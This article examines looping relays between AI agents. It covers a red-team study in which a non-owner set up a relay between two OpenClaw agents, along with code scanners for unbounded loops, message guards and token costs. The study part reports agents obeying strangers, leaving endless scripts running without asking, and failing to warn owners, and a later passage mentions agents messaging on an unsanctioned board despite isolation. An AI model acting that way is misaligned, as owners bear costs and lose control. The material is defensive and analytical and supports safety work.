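Futurism's *That Escalated Quickly* quotes OpenClaw's documentation, which assumes "one trusted operator boundary", but adds that nothing prevents several people from controlling the same agent. It also cites the security firm Gen Threat Labs, which found more than 18,000 OpenClaw installations exposed to attacks from the internet. Unsafe setups therefore also exist outside laboratories, though the figure doesn't measure how many owners let strangers write to their agents in a shared channel.

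### A false alarm

The idea for the experiment came from a mistake. Some of the agents had been answering each other, and their owner panicked and shut Flux down. It turned out that a person had been stepping in every few messages to prompt them to write more. Shapira and colleagues call the shutdown an overreaction, but the idea of an endless exchange interested them enough that they tried to produce one.

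This mistake is easy to make because an occasional line from a person is easy to overlook among long messages from agents, and an owner can't tell from the number of messages who is keeping the exchange going. The owner can find out by checking what triggered each run, or by asking the people in the channel to stop writing for a few minutes. If the agents then go quiet, a person was probably keeping the exchange going.

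### Three attempts before the relay

A non-owner made four attempts to get the agents into a loop, all through Discord. In the first, they asked Ash to look for recently modified files and keep checking until nothing had changed. Ash found one, HEARTBEAT.md, which a scheduled job had updated. It checked at longer and longer intervals for about three minutes until it met the request's stopping condition, then reported that the files were stable and stopped.

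The second request, which led to Ash's two endless background scripts, was meant to make that impossible. Ash had to update and monitor the same file, HEARTBEAT.md, so every check would change it. Ash might have gone on forever if it had done the checking itself instead of leaving it to the scripts.

The non-owner then asked what would happen with ten files instead of one. Ash correctly listed the problems, including wasted resources and processes that would be hard to stop later, but it did not apply this reasoning to what it had just done. It left the two scripts running, did not ask whether the person had wanted permanent monitoring, and offered to build a version that could handle more files.

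For the third attempt, the non-owner asked Ash to contact Flux on Discord and compare notes on their recent projects. Both agents joined in, but Flux mistook its own earlier messages, which appeared in the channel with its user ID, for those of a second copy of itself. It concluded that the two were "the same agent in two session contexts", or copies made from the same files, and began to post its source code in the channel to compare itself with the supposed copy.

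Ash correctly wrote that Flux was reading its own messages as another Flux's replies, but did nothing to stop it. After about six minutes, Flux worked out the mistake and ended its conversation with itself. Software can prevent this by not letting an agent's own messages start runs, but those messages can still confuse the model if they appear in its context without a clear label.

### The relay

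The fourth attempt was the relay. The non-owner told both agents to keep replying and started them off with a question about how agents can coordinate.

Over the next hour, the conversation became a joint project. Besides their coordination protocol, Ash and Flux created a skill called AGENT-COORDINATION. A skill is a file of instructions that an agent can load into its context when needed, so this one could have kept influencing the agents after the conversation ended.

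Shapira and colleagues take the project as a sign that agents may spend resources on unintended tasks, even when nobody is attacking them. But the opening question was about coordination, so the agents didn't choose the subject themselves. The case is better evidence that two agents can turn a discussion into work than that they choose new goals unprompted.

Scheduled jobs seem to have run at least part of the exchange. According to the report, the relay ended when the agents stopped their "relay cron jobs", which may include Flux's polling job.

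Scheduled jobs also often failed in the first part of the study, when the relay took place. The researchers write that an upgrade on February 10, two days after the relay, fixed this, though the timeline on the project's home page puts an upgrade on February 8. With a working scheduler, the same instruction might have produced a different exchange.

### Nine days or one hour

The team published the first version of its report on February 23. The two accounts agree on the instruction and on what the agents produced, but differ on almost everything that would help to estimate the cost:

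| | First version | Revised report |
|---|---|---|
| Length | At least nine days | About one hour, on February 8 |
| How it ended | The owner intervened after more than a week | The agents stopped their own scheduled jobs |
| Tokens used | About 60,000 | No figure in the case study |

Nine days is 216 hours, so the first version overstated the length by a factor of about 200. It also gave two inconsistent accounts of the ending. In one, the exchange was still going on at the time of writing, and in the other, the owner had intervened.

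The relay began on February 8, and the project's timeline has the study ending on February 17, exactly nine days later. The error may have come from counting the days between these dates without checking whether the agents were still writing. The polling job had no end date, which could have made the exchange seem ongoing. This is only a guess, since the revised case study gives no reason for the change.

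The token figure was already hard to reconcile with nine days of conversation. Over that time, 60,000 tokens come to about 280 an hour for both agents together, or roughly 200 words. That might be enough for an occasional message, but not for the text the models had to read, which included their instruction files on every turn. If each turn used 5,000 tokens in total, 60,000 would cover only 12 turns, little more than one a day. The figure may include only the text the agents wrote, or only part of the exchange.

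Neither version gives the number of messages, and there is no reliable token count for the corrected hour, so the case can't show how many tokens the relay used per message. The revised case study dropped the 60,000-token figure along with the nine-day duration, so it would be wrong to combine the two accounts and say that the relay used 60,000 tokens in an hour.

The Decoder's *An OpenClaw AI agent asked to delete a confidential email...* still gives the first account, in which the conversation ran for at least nine days and used roughly 60,000 tokens. The agents in fact stopped within about an hour, but readers who know the experiment only from such summaries will think the loop ran unnoticed for more than a week.

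### Checking the report against the logs

The correction probably came from a check of the whole report against the agents' records. On the project's home page, Shapira and colleagues reproduce a February 22 message in which Wendler proposed giving Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, access to all the team's logs. Claude Code would compare the case studies with the logs, "to make sure we report accurately", and add links so that readers could do the same. The first version of the report came out the next day and still gave the experiment's length as nine days.

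Wendler then directed Claude Code for about eight hours as it built the project's website from the paper and the session logs of five agents. Bau Lab's *Agents of Chaos — Suggestions*, a page on that website, collects proposed corrections from what it calls "log-based proofreading". Each proposal must cite evidence from the Discord or OpenClaw logs, and one category is for claims in the paper that the logs contradict. Co-authors and reviewers can comment and vote on the proposals.

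For the relay, the revised case study links to the log of the Discord channel #looping and to Ash's session log for February 8, but not to a session log for Flux, the agent that created the polling job. The channel's timestamps can show when the agents stopped posting, but a scheduled job can keep running without posting anything.

It is less clear whether Flux's polling job also stopped. According to the home page, both agents terminated their cron jobs, which suggests that it did, but the revised case study still lists the indefinite job among the "permanent infrastructure changes" that the requests left on the owner's server. That wording was already in the first version, and the team may simply have kept it. The home page also still calls the case "The Infinite Loop".

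The revised case study also kept the claim that all four attempts used a disproportionate amount of computing resources, but in the first attempt Ash checked some files for three minutes and stopped, which the same case study describes as reasonable.

### One staged relay as evidence

The experiment establishes that a non-owner can start a relay at the owner's expense. One example is enough to establish this. Shapira and colleagues chose their method to show that weaknesses exist under realistic conditions, not to estimate how often they occur.

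The non-owner didn't need to deceive the agents or break into anything. In another case study, non-owners asked agents to run commands, move files and hand over information, and the agents complied with most requests that didn't look harmful, even when the owner had nothing to gain. An invitation to talk to another agent looks harmless too, because the harm is the cost of the exchange, which isn't visible in the request.

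One relay in four attempts does not show how often relays happen, because the attempts used different requests and the researchers wrote each one to cause a loop. They also tried many things during the study and did not document every unsuccessful attempt. A useful estimate would require giving the same instruction many times to different pairs of agents and recording how many messages each pair exchanged.

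Such a test would also have to vary the model. Ash and Flux ran on the same one, so it's unknown how long two copies of Claude Opus 4.6, or a mixed pair, would have continued. The instruction to keep replying is a plausible reason why the fourth attempt lasted an hour and the third six minutes, but with one run of each, the difference could also be due to chance. This pair stopped by itself, but another pair might not.

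The correction makes the relay less alarming as an attack. A non-owner who wanted to use up an owner's money would have had to restart these agents about every hour. The same study includes a quicker way to do damage. One researcher sent more than ten emails with attachments of about 10 megabytes each, and the email server stopped working after the tenth. The agent handling the mail didn't warn its owner about the growing storage use.

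### Repetition without an attacker

Agents in the study could also start talking to each other after a routine request from their owner. Doug and Mira's owner reminded them to check their emails and deal with all replies. Both posted summaries of their recent work in a shared Discord channel, then read and answered each other's summaries without further prompting from the researchers.

The summaries showed that the same researcher had asked both agents to move a file. Mira had done it and Doug had refused. Doug warned Mira that the request looked like an attempt to learn about their systems, and after several rounds Mira announced that it would refuse such requests in future. The agents stopped once they had settled this question. The researchers found no lasting record of the policy in Mira's memory files, so the conversation may have changed less than Mira's message suggested.

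People initiated most of the agents' actions. The agents rarely set up scheduled jobs unless an owner told them to, and they tended to ask for detailed instructions even when told to work independently. This makes it less likely that these agents would often have drifted into long exchanges, although models that take more initiative might behave differently.

The agent that kept answering the same emails is the clearest case of unwanted repetition without an attacker. Shapira and colleagues attribute the repetition to the lack of a stopping condition. An agent told to respond "when appropriate" must judge at every check whether a message still needs an answer, and a message it has already answered can still seem to need one.

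Getting this simple task right took several days of revised instructions. The agent's own tracking method relied on the model to record each answer and check the record before writing the next. The later rule, which limited the agent to unread emails, used the unread mark that email software already keeps. However, if an owner opens a message before the agent's next check, the agent may miss it. Researchers compare the process to debugging ordinary software, except that they corrected plain-language instructions instead of code.

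The unread rule keeps an agent from answering the same email twice, but it would not stop a relay by email. If the other correspondent is also an agent, each of its replies arrives as a new, unread message, and the rule allows an answer to every one.

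## Searching agent code for loops without an effective limit

A developer can find some endless loops before anyone runs the agent, because the repetition is visible in the program's code. In July 2026, Hou and colleagues published *When Agents Do Not Stop*, which describes a tool for this called IAL-Scan. The tool looks for infinite agentic loops and reports one only if three conditions hold:

- the code contains a path that leads from an agent's action back to the same action;
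- the path reaches something costly, such as a model call, or adds to stored data, such as the conversation history; and
- no effective limit covers the repetition.

IAL-Scan found 68 confirmed loops of this kind in 47 projects. It would not have found the relay that Shapira and colleagues set up between Ash and Flux, because the sentence that started it was in a chat message, not in the code that IAL-Scan searches.

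### A web-search agent without a limit

Hou and colleagues illustrate the problem with an agent that searches the web. In simplified form, its main loop works like this:

```
finish_reason = "tool_calls"
while finish_reason == "tool_calls":
    reply = call_model(messages)
    messages.append(reply)
    if reply.tool_calls:
        messages.append(search_web(reply.tool_calls))
    finish_reason = reply.finish_reason
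```

Each reply from the model includes a label, `finish_reason`. The value `tool_calls` means that the reply contains a request to use a tool, which here is a web search. The program runs the search, adds the results to `messages` and calls the model again. When a reply contains no search request, the label changes and the loop ends.

This loop has an exit, and the model will probably trigger it in most runs, but the exit depends entirely on the model's output. If the search service keeps returning an error and the model keeps trying again, nothing in the code limits the number of searches, and `messages` grows on every pass until the text no longer fits into the model's context. Hou and colleagues therefore record the exit but don't count it as a limit. A counter that ended the loop after 20 passes, whatever the label, would count as a limit.

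### From source code to a list of loops

Many loops in agent code are harder to spot because they don't contain the word `while`. In LangGraph, a developer can create a loop by connecting a model step to a tool step and the tool step back to the model step. In AutoGen, a group chat repeats because the framework keeps choosing the next speaker.

IAL-Scan first translates code from eight frameworks into a common form. The frameworks are LangChain, LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen, LlamaIndex, the OpenAI Agents SDK, Google ADK and Semantic Kernel. The common form records what controls each repetition, which operations call a model or a tool, which data grows, and where the exits and limits are. For example, `max_turns` in one framework and `recursion_limit` in another both become limits attached to a particular part of the program.

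The second step builds a graph of what can trigger what. In the web-search example, arrows lead from the loop to the model call and the update of `messages`, and another arrow leads back to the start of the loop.

Third, the tool looks for cycles, which are groups of nodes that can all reach one another or single nodes that lead back to themselves. It ignores exits at this stage. It keeps a cycle only if the agent can reach it from its normal starting point and the cycle reaches a costly or growing operation. It also drops common harmless patterns, such as code that reads a long list page by page.

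The tool then works out what decides whether each cycle continues, which may be fixed program logic, the model's output, the result of a tool call, an error or outside data. Finally, it checks whether a limit covers the cycle.

This process left 340 candidates in 264 projects. A language model, GPT-5.5, read the code around each one and removed those it judged limited or irrelevant. It could not add candidates, and the tool accepted a removal only if the code supported the model's reason. The researchers reviewed the remaining 74 reports by hand.

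### When a limit covers a loop

Suppose one agent writes a report and a second evaluates it. The program sends rejected drafts back to the writer. The developer limits the writer to 10 turns per draft, and the writer normally needs four. After 100 rejections, the writer has taken 400 turns without reaching the limit, because the count restarts with every draft. The limit covers the inner loop, in which the writer calls its tools, but not the outer loop between writer and evaluator. Limiting the outer loop to five drafts would keep the writer to at most 50 turns in total.

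A loop in an example virtual assistant from NVIDIA could escape a limit in a similar way. The program calls a model inside a `while True` loop. If the reply is empty, it adds the message "Respond with a real output." and calls the model again. If a developer puts such a loop inside a single LangGraph node, `recursion_limit` doesn't count the passes, because LangGraph only counts steps from node to node.

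A program can run forever even if every step has a limit. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) studies programs in which a failed step can send work back to an earlier step, which the paper calls repair. A repair has to restore the attempts of the steps that run again, since they may have none left. If each step also has its own limit on repairs, two steps can keep repairing each other "with both counters showing credit".

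Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore require a single limit on repairs that applies to the whole run and never resets. If the program allows *R* repairs, the total number of attempts is at most (*R* + 1) times the sum of the steps' own limits. For example, a program with two steps of three attempts each and two repairs can make at most 3 × 6 = 18 attempts.

The count also has to survive a program restart, so their software reads the number of past repairs from a saved log. When they removed this safeguard to see whether their tests would catch the fault, the test never finished. They also found six limits in their own work that they had declared but no code enforced. A `max_attempts` setting in a configuration file is therefore weak evidence that a loop will stop.

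### What the scan found

Hou and colleagues ran IAL-Scan on 6,549 Python projects from GitHub, with about 33 million lines of code. They included only applications with at least one star, GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark, and left out tutorials and the frameworks themselves. The tool produced 74 reports, of which 68 were correct, a precision of 91.9%. In the other six cases, the loop had a limit that the tool didn't detect. One program, for example, relied on a framework's default of three iterations.

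| Type of loop | Confirmed loops | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Retries without a limit | 17 | 10 |
| Tool calls without a limit | 16 | 11 |
| Multi-agent chat without a turn limit | 14 | 13 |
| Workflow loop without an effective limit | 9 | 8 |
| Messages that re-enter the program without a limit | 7 | 2 |
| Other feedback between agents or runs | 5 | 4 |

The first three types account for 47 of the 68 loops. Multi-agent chat alone accounts for 14, or 20.6%, and it affected more projects than any other type. It is also the type most like a relay, although one program runs all the agents.

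The retries are often a side effect of careful programming. In a project called LiteRAG, the program keeps asking a model for a plan until it gets one it can use, ignoring any errors in reading the plan. If the model keeps getting the format wrong, the program could make an unlimited number of paid calls.

The reviewers confirmed a report if they agreed that the path continued or stopped depending on outputs at run time and that no strong limit covered it. They did not have to see the program run endlessly, so the results show that these loops could run up costs, but not how often they have.

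Only 0.7% of the projects had a confirmed loop. Liu (2026), in *λ_A*, reports a much higher figure. In 88 of 835 agent configuration files, or about 11%, Liu's tool found no way to end the agent's loop. The gap may come partly from what each tool reads. Liu checked 50 errors of various kinds that the tool had reported from configuration files alone, and 23 were false alarms because the missing setting was supplied elsewhere, for example in the Python code. When the tool also read the Python code, it resolved 22 of the 23.

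The tools also differ in what they accept as a way to stop. Liu's rule for group chats reports an error only if a chat has neither a turn limit nor a test for a closing message, so a chat that relies only on a model writing "TERMINATE" would pass. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) checks whether every step that the program can reach has a path to an exit. This check is quick, since its running time grows in proportion to the size of the graph, and it catches loops with no exit. But the web-search agent would pass it, because that agent has an exit.

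### How many loops the scan missed

Hou and colleagues looked for loops that IAL-Scan had missed but did not estimate their total number. They compared IAL-Scan with two other methods, both using GPT-5.5. In one, the coding agent Codex examined a whole project, and in the other, the model read the Python files one at a time. Together, the two methods flagged 239 places that IAL-Scan had not reported, and seven of these were real loops. Some of the seven were agent conversations without an effective limit.

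That makes 75 known loops, of which IAL-Scan found 68, or 91%. The true share could be much lower, because the researchers ran the other two methods only on the 264 projects in which IAL-Scan had already found candidates, not on the other 6,285. Even within the 264, Codex hit a time or error limit in 75 projects, and the file-by-file method read only 12,958 of 34,634 files.

The same comparison makes IAL-Scan look somewhat better than it is, because it covers only the 68 confirmed loops that IAL-Scan itself reported. The seven loops it missed are left out, so it is listed with none missed. Codex found 50 of the 68, and the file-by-file method found 23. IAL-Scan has a clearer advantage in token use, with about 4,200 tokens per project against about 142,000 for Codex.

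A single scan can also miss loops that a repeat would catch. The search for cycles gave the same 340 candidates every time, but the language model's filtering varied. Three runs kept 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed loops, and a run with the smaller model GPT-5.4 mini kept only 41. A developer who skipped the filter would keep all 68 but have to sort through 272 false alarms.

### The halting problem

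No tool can correctly decide for every program whether it will stop. Alan Turing proved this in the 1930s, and the question is known as the halting problem.

The proof starts by supposing that such a tool, Checker, exists and can correctly determine whether any program stops or runs forever. Someone could then write a second program, Contrary, that runs Checker on Contrary's own code. Contrary then loops forever if the result is "stops", and stops if the result is "runs forever". Checker is wrong either way, so it can't exist. More computing power or a better language model doesn't change this.

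The proof rules out a tool that is right about every program, but a tool can still be right about many and answer "unknown" for the rest. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 2,328 C programs. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, came close to the best specialized tools at predicting whether a program stops, but were much worse at proving it. When GPT-5 correctly answered that a program could run forever, it gave a valid proof only 41% of the time. Newer models would probably do better, but agent code is harder to analyze, because whether the web-search agent stops depends on what a model writes during the run, which the code doesn't determine.

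Checking code for an enforced limit doesn't require predicting the model's behavior. If a program adds one to a counter on every pass and stops at 20, it makes at most 20 passes, whatever the model writes. Liu proved this for agent loops with a step limit and had the proof checked by computer. Bhardwaj and colleagues proved a similar result for repeated attempts at a task. Both proofs assume that every model or tool call ends, so each call needs its own time limit. The proofs also hold for a limit of a million steps, which might be too high to control costs in practice.

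An effective limit ensures that a loop will stop, but a loop without one may stop anyway, as the web-search agent usually would. IAL-Scan therefore reports loops that could run indefinitely, without predicting that they will.

Deciding whether a limit is effective can also be impossible in general. Sultan and colleagues point out that, by Rice's theorem, the same obstacle applies to every non-trivial question about what programs do. A developer could hide a counter in code so convoluted that no tool could tell whether the counter ever reaches 20. IAL-Scan's six false alarms came from much simpler limits that it failed to recognize. Agent software can make limits easier to check by enforcing them itself in one known place, as Bhardwaj and colleagues' software does.

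### Loops that are not in the code

In the relay, each agent's Gateway only waited for messages and answered them, as chat programs normally do. IAL-Scan filters out loops that only process a stream of incoming data. The agents' messages also passed through Discord, so neither program's code contained the whole cycle. OpenClaw is not one of the eight frameworks that IAL-Scan supports, but adding it would not solve this problem.

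A more ambitious tool could take both programs and a list of their shared channels, and add the missing arrows to the graph. It would then find a cycle between any two agents that can answer each other, including Doug and Mira, who used theirs to solve a problem. Ash and Flux's exchange differed because of an instruction to keep replying, which a search of the code could not have found before someone typed it.

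Agents can also create loops after the scan. Ash wrote its two endless scripts while it was running, and Flux set up its polling job during the relay. Xavier and colleagues similarly note that when a workflow changes during use, the earlier guarantees may no longer hold unless someone checks the new version. Agent software could scan each script before running it, which might have caught Ash's scripts.

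Other methods look for repetition while the agent is running. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests comparing each action and its result with recent ones, and treating the agent as probably stuck if a numerical measure of meaning rates consecutive actions as more than 95% similar. This could catch an agent that keeps running the same failing search but, like a filter for duplicate text, could miss a relay.

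The guide also suggests stopping an agent that makes no progress for a set number of steps. Bhardwaj and colleagues' software has such a rule and measures progress with a separate check that the agent can't alter. For Doug and Mira, the check could have tested whether Mira's machine had downloaded a paper. A developer would have had to invent a task for Ash and Flux before the rule could apply to them.

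## Limits on messages between agents in the software of 2026

A relay can stay within every limit on single runs because each of its runs is short. The software that delivers messages between agents is better placed to stop it because it can count messages across runs. OpenClaw has three limits of this kind, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has several more. Most of these limits only restrict how fast agents can write to each other, so two agents that write slowly enough can continue indefinitely.

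### Replies between OpenClaw sessions

OpenClaw agents can message each other without a chat service like Discord. One agent calls the `sessions_send` tool with a message for another session, and the Gateway delivers it. After the second agent answers, the two can take turns replying. OpenClaw's *Session Tools* (2026), which dates from January 4, when the software was still called Clawdbot, gives a default maximum of five such replies. At first, owners could only lower this limit. A copy of *Session Tools* from after the name change gives the permitted range as 0 to 5. The newer *Session tools* gives a range of 0 to 20, with the same default of five.

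By default, one call to the tool leads to at most eight messages: the original message, the first answer, five further replies and a closing announcement, which the second agent can post in its own chat channel. That agent can also end the exchange early by replying with a fixed marker.

The cap applies to the whole exchange, so it would end a relay that used `sessions_send`, the only tool for which OpenClaw documents it. Ash and Flux wrote to each other on Discord, where each message reached the other agent as ordinary chat, so the cap presumably didn't apply to them. By default, an agent's session tools reach only its current session and any helper agents started from it. An owner has to widen this setting before two separate agents can use `sessions_send`, whereas Discord accepts messages from other bots without a settings change.

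An exchange can also continue on Discord, where the five-reply limit doesn't apply. If the closing announcement goes to a channel that a third agent reads, it arrives as a new message and can start a run.

### The guard on pairs of bots

For chat services, OpenClaw has a separate guard that counts the messages between two bots in one conversation, adding both directions together. By default, a pair can exchange 20 messages within 60 seconds. If the pair exceeds this, the Gateway doesn't start any runs for the pair's messages for the next 60 seconds.

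The 60 seconds are a sliding window, which means that the software always counts back from the newest message. Suppose two bots take turns writing, with one message every two seconds:

| Time | Message | Messages in the last 60 seconds | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 1st | 1 | The other bot answers |
| 38 seconds | 20th | 20 | The other bot answers |
| 40 seconds | 21st | 21 | The pause begins and nobody answers |
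| 100 seconds | None | 1 | The pause ends |

A count that restarted every minute would be easier to get around. The bots could exchange 20 messages in the last seconds of one minute and 20 more in the first seconds of the next.

When the pause ends in this example, the relay probably doesn't resume, because the 21st message went unanswered and neither bot has anything new to answer. The weekly limit on holiday notices ends an email loop for the same reason. However, the 21st message can stay visible in the conversation. If a polling job or a person's message later triggers one of the agents, the model may reply to the 21st message and restart the relay.

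A slower relay never triggers the pause. According to what appears to be an older version of the documentation, OpenClaw's guard "prevents two bot identities from replying to each other indefinitely". The current version omits that claim and includes the caveat that "slower exchanges below the budget can continue". At 20 messages a minute, a pair can send 1,200 messages an hour and 28,800 a day without a pause.

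Lowering the limit reduces this total only in proportion. One of OpenClaw's sample configurations allows five messages per window in certain rooms, which still permits 7,200 a day. A longer window would help more. If the software accepts a window of 86,400 seconds (one day), an owner could allow a pair 200 messages a day, which should be plenty for an exchange like Doug and Mira's. A pointless relay could still send 200 messages every day, but no longer thousands.

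Each allowance also applies to only one pair of bots in one conversation. On Discord and Slack, the software counts each channel separately, so two bots that share ten channels have ten allowances. On Telegram, a forum chat contains several topics, but one allowance covers them all, so a pair can't get a new allowance by switching topics.

Adding agents to a channel also adds pairs. Five agents form ten pairs, and if each agent posts 10 messages a minute, no pair exceeds 20 messages a minute. The channel then receives 50 messages a minute, or 72,000 a day, and each message can start a run for each of the other four agents.

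### The February relay under the guard

Shapira and colleagues don't say how many messages Ash and Flux exchanged, so whether the guard would have paused them depends on how long the messages were and how quickly the agents wrote them. The table is based on the assumptions that the model writes 50 tokens a second and that everything else, such as reading the context and delivering the reply, takes two seconds per message. Neither number comes from the experiment.

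| Assumed length of each message | Time per message | Messages per minute | Effect of the guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens (about 20 words) | 2.5 seconds | 24 | Pause at the 21st message |
| 200 tokens (about 150 words) | 6 seconds | 10 | None, with 600 messages in an hour |
| 600 tokens (about 450 words) | 14 seconds | About 4 | None, with about 260 messages in an hour |

Ash and Flux's messages about coordination were probably closer to 200 or 600 tokens than to 25, and working on their protocol and skill file would have slowed them further. If so, the relay would have run for its full hour without a pause.

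Long replies don't change this much, even though OpenClaw may split a reply into several chat messages. A reply of 1,200 tokens would take about 26 seconds. If OpenClaw split it into four messages and the guard counted each one, the pair would still produce only about nine messages a minute.

The guard may be even looser for agents on separate Gateways, as these two were. It applies to incoming messages, and a Gateway normally filters out its own agent's posts, so each Gateway might count only half of the exchange. The two agents together could then send up to 40 messages a minute, or 57,600 a day, and even the pair with 25-token messages would continue without a pause.

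### Groups that answer one message

OpenClaw's third limit applies to groups in which several agents receive the same incoming message and can respond to each other over several rounds. A group gets at most four rounds, including the first, and 32 "participant turns". OpenClaw counts a turn each time it starts an agent, so each turn is a whole run of that agent.

The size of the group determines which limit applies first. Five agents reach the four-round limit after 20 runs. Eight agents reach the four-round limit and the 32-run limit at the same time. Twelve agents use 24 runs in two rounds, which leaves only eight for the third. The discussion ends earlier if every agent passes or someone cancels it.

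Agents in a round can run at the same time, so the software reserves their runs before starting them. Suppose a group has used 30 of its 32 runs and five agents are ready to answer. If each agent's process checked the total separately, all five might read 30 and start, bringing the total to 35. With reservations, the first two agents get the remaining runs and the other three don't start.

This caps the total number of runs across all the agents and all their chains of replies. In the earlier example, where five agents answered every message separately, a counter on each chain allowed 1,398,101 messages. With this cap, the same five agents get 20 runs in total. The number of chat messages can be higher, because one run may send several.

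But the cap applies separately to each original message. If a bot outside the group replies to the group's posts, its reply can set off another four rounds. An outside bot that writes once a minute stays far below the pair guard's limit, yet at 32 runs per message it could cause up to 46,080 runs a day. For messages that arrive from a chat service, OpenClaw advises owners to keep both the pair guard and the rules on who may write to the agents switched on.

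### Messages between Claude Code sessions

A person may have several Claude Code sessions open at once, each working on a different part of a project. The model in one session can message another without the person asking it to, for example to warn it that a database has changed. If the receiving session is idle, the message starts a new run, which counts toward the person's usage as a typed prompt would.

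According to Claude Code's documentation, the receiving session has three protections against loops. It limits the rate of messages from each sender, drops identical messages that arrive close together, and queues at most 50 messages for the model to read. If one of these limits drops a message from an interactive session on the same computer, the software tells that session which limit applied and instructs the model not to resend right away.

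Claude Code also blocks rapid bursts of messages before they leave the sending session and tells the model to wait or to combine the remaining messages into one. Before version 2.1.236, it reported these messages as sent even though the receiving session had dropped them, so a model could have waited for a reply that would never come.

The documentation's conclusion that a loop between two sessions "stops on its own" is plausible for fast loops and for sessions that keep repeating the same text, but it doesn't follow for slow loops with varied messages. Suppose one session changes some code and asks another to test it. The second spends four minutes on the tests, then reports the result and suggests an improvement, which the first spends four minutes making. If they continue like this, they send 360 messages a day. No two are identical, and the queue never holds more than one. The documentation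 gives no figure for the rate limit, but a limit low enough to stop one message every four minutes would also interfere with normal work.

Telling the sender when a message is dropped keeps important messages, such as a warning about a broken database, from getting lost. In a loop, however, the notice prompts the sender to try again later, whereas dropping the message silently might have ended the exchange.

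Claude Code's design also makes loops less likely to start, because a model has to call a tool to write to another session. If it finishes its work without calling the tool, the other session receives nothing, so a loop continues only if both models call the tool every time. In an OpenClaw chat, by contrast, the Gateway posts the model's final reply unless the model uses the "no reply" marker.

A session can also ask for a single notice when another session on the same computer next becomes idle or closes. Asking for the notice alone doesn't start a run or use tokens in the watched session, so the model has less reason to keep asking whether the other session has finished, or to set up a polling job like Flux's. The request expires after 12 hours.

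Some messages between computers can't start a loop because they have no reply address. This happens when the sending session isn't connected to Remote Control, the service that links a person's sessions on different machines. The message arrives, but the receiving model can't answer it. Autoresponders similarly use an empty return address.

The person who runs the sessions can set each one to accept, hold or refuse messages from the others. Held messages wait until that person approves them or changes the settings. Refusing messages ends a loop, however slow or varied, but also blocks the warnings that the feature is meant to deliver.

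### Choosing which bots to answer

OpenClaw's `allowBots` setting lets an agent answer all messages from other bots, none of them, or, with the value `"mentions"`, only those that mention it by name. A sample configuration from OpenClaw uses `"mentions"` for Matrix and Slack.

This rule would suit an exchange like Doug and Mira's, in which the agents could mention each other whenever they needed help. Once the download worked, Mira could write "It works now" without a mention, and Doug's software would not start a run. The exchange would end unless an agent added a mention, instead of continuing by default as it does under the ordinary rule.

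Requiring a mention is a weaker protection against an instruction to keep talking. If a non-owner tells two agents to mention each other in every message, the relay continues. The same happens if the software automatically mentions the author of each message it answers. An owner who sees no need for contact between bots is safer with `allowBots: false`.

The three settings affect a relay differently:

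| Setting | Bot messages that start runs | Effect on a relay |
|---|---|---|
| `true` | All that pass the channel's usual checks | Continues if it stays below the pair guard's limit |
| `"mentions"` | Those that mention the agent | Ends when a message leaves out the mention |
| `false` | None | Ends at the next message, unless a scheduled job or a person continues it |

### Bots without a reliable identity

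All of these rules require the software to identify which messages come from bots. Discord and Slack supply this information with each message. On Matrix, OpenClaw's pair guard covers only accounts that the owner has listed as bots, so it doesn't count exchanges with another person's agent if the owner hasn't listed that agent's account.

Telegram identifies a bot that writes under its own name, but not one that posts on behalf of a channel or as an anonymous group administrator. OpenClaw acknowledges that two bots posting only as a channel are "not bounded by this guard". An agent that uses a person's account would cause a similar problem on any service, since OpenClaw's guard ignores messages from people.

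OpenClaw advises developers not to use the pair guard for a service until the software can identify both participants. This avoids pausing people by mistake, but leaves other services without the guard. The guard currently works on Discord, Feishu (a Chinese workplace app), Google Chat, Matrix, Mattermost, Slack and Telegram. It doesn't cover email, and the agents in the February study had email accounts, so a pair paused on Discord could have continued by email.

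Agents may also find a channel that nobody set up for them, and a limit on approved channels would not apply there. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that in July 2026 roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board, although the company had meant to isolate them from one another.

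## What a relay costs and how a budget caps the total

In a relay, the owner pays mostly for what the agents read, because the model rereads its instructions and the earlier messages on every turn. A rate limit only slows this spending, so an owner who wants to know the maximum cost of an exchange needs a total budget. The budget works only if all the agents share it and the software checks it before spending.

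### Tokens read and tokens written

Suppose two agents exchange *n* messages of *m* tokens each, and every reply takes one turn. On each turn, the model also reads *s* tokens of fixed text, such as its instructions and tool descriptions. Together the agents write *nm* tokens.

To write the first message, the model reads only the fixed text. It reads *s* + *m* tokens for the second message, *s* + 2*m* for the third and *s* + (*n* − 1)*m* for the last. The total is:

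*ns* + *mn*(*n* − 1)/2

The first part grows in step with the number of messages. The second grows with roughly the square of that number.

If agents reread 10,000 tokens of fixed text and all earlier messages before writing each new one, an exchange of 400 messages of 150 tokens (about 110 words) has them write 60,000 tokens and read about 16 million. Fixed text accounts for 4 million of the tokens read, and earlier messages for almost 12 million. By the 135th message, the agents have read more conversation than fixed text. In an exchange of 800 messages, they would read about 56 million tokens, 3.5 times as many as in one of 400.

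Tool use increases the total. If the model looks up a file before each reply, each message takes two turns, and the software sends nearly the same context twice. The agents then read about 32 million tokens, plus the contents of the files.

Prices vary between models and change often. At an illustrative $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, writing costs 60 cents and reading about $32. The cost per message rises as the exchange continues, from 2 cents for the first message to 14 cents for the last. If the agents have different owners, each owner pays about half.

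Ash and Flux's relay was first reported to have used 60,000 tokens, a figure that has since been dropped. If it counted only the tokens the agents wrote, and the exchange resembled this example, the relay would have cost about $33 at these prices. If it also counted the tokens they read, the relay would have cost at most 60 cents.

### Context limits and cached text

The cost per turn can't keep growing, because every model has a maximum context and the software eventually has to drop or summarize older messages. If the software limits the context to 40,000 tokens, the conversation in the example reaches that limit after 200 messages, and the model reads 40,000 tokens on every later turn. The 400 messages then take about 13 million tokens instead of 16 million.

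The difference is much larger in a long relay. OpenClaw's pair guard lets through at most 28,800 messages a day without a pause. At that rate, agents that kept every message in context would read more than 62 billion tokens on the first day. With the 40,000-token limit, they would read about 1.15 billion, for roughly $2,300. The second day would cost about the same, because the total cost now grows linearly.

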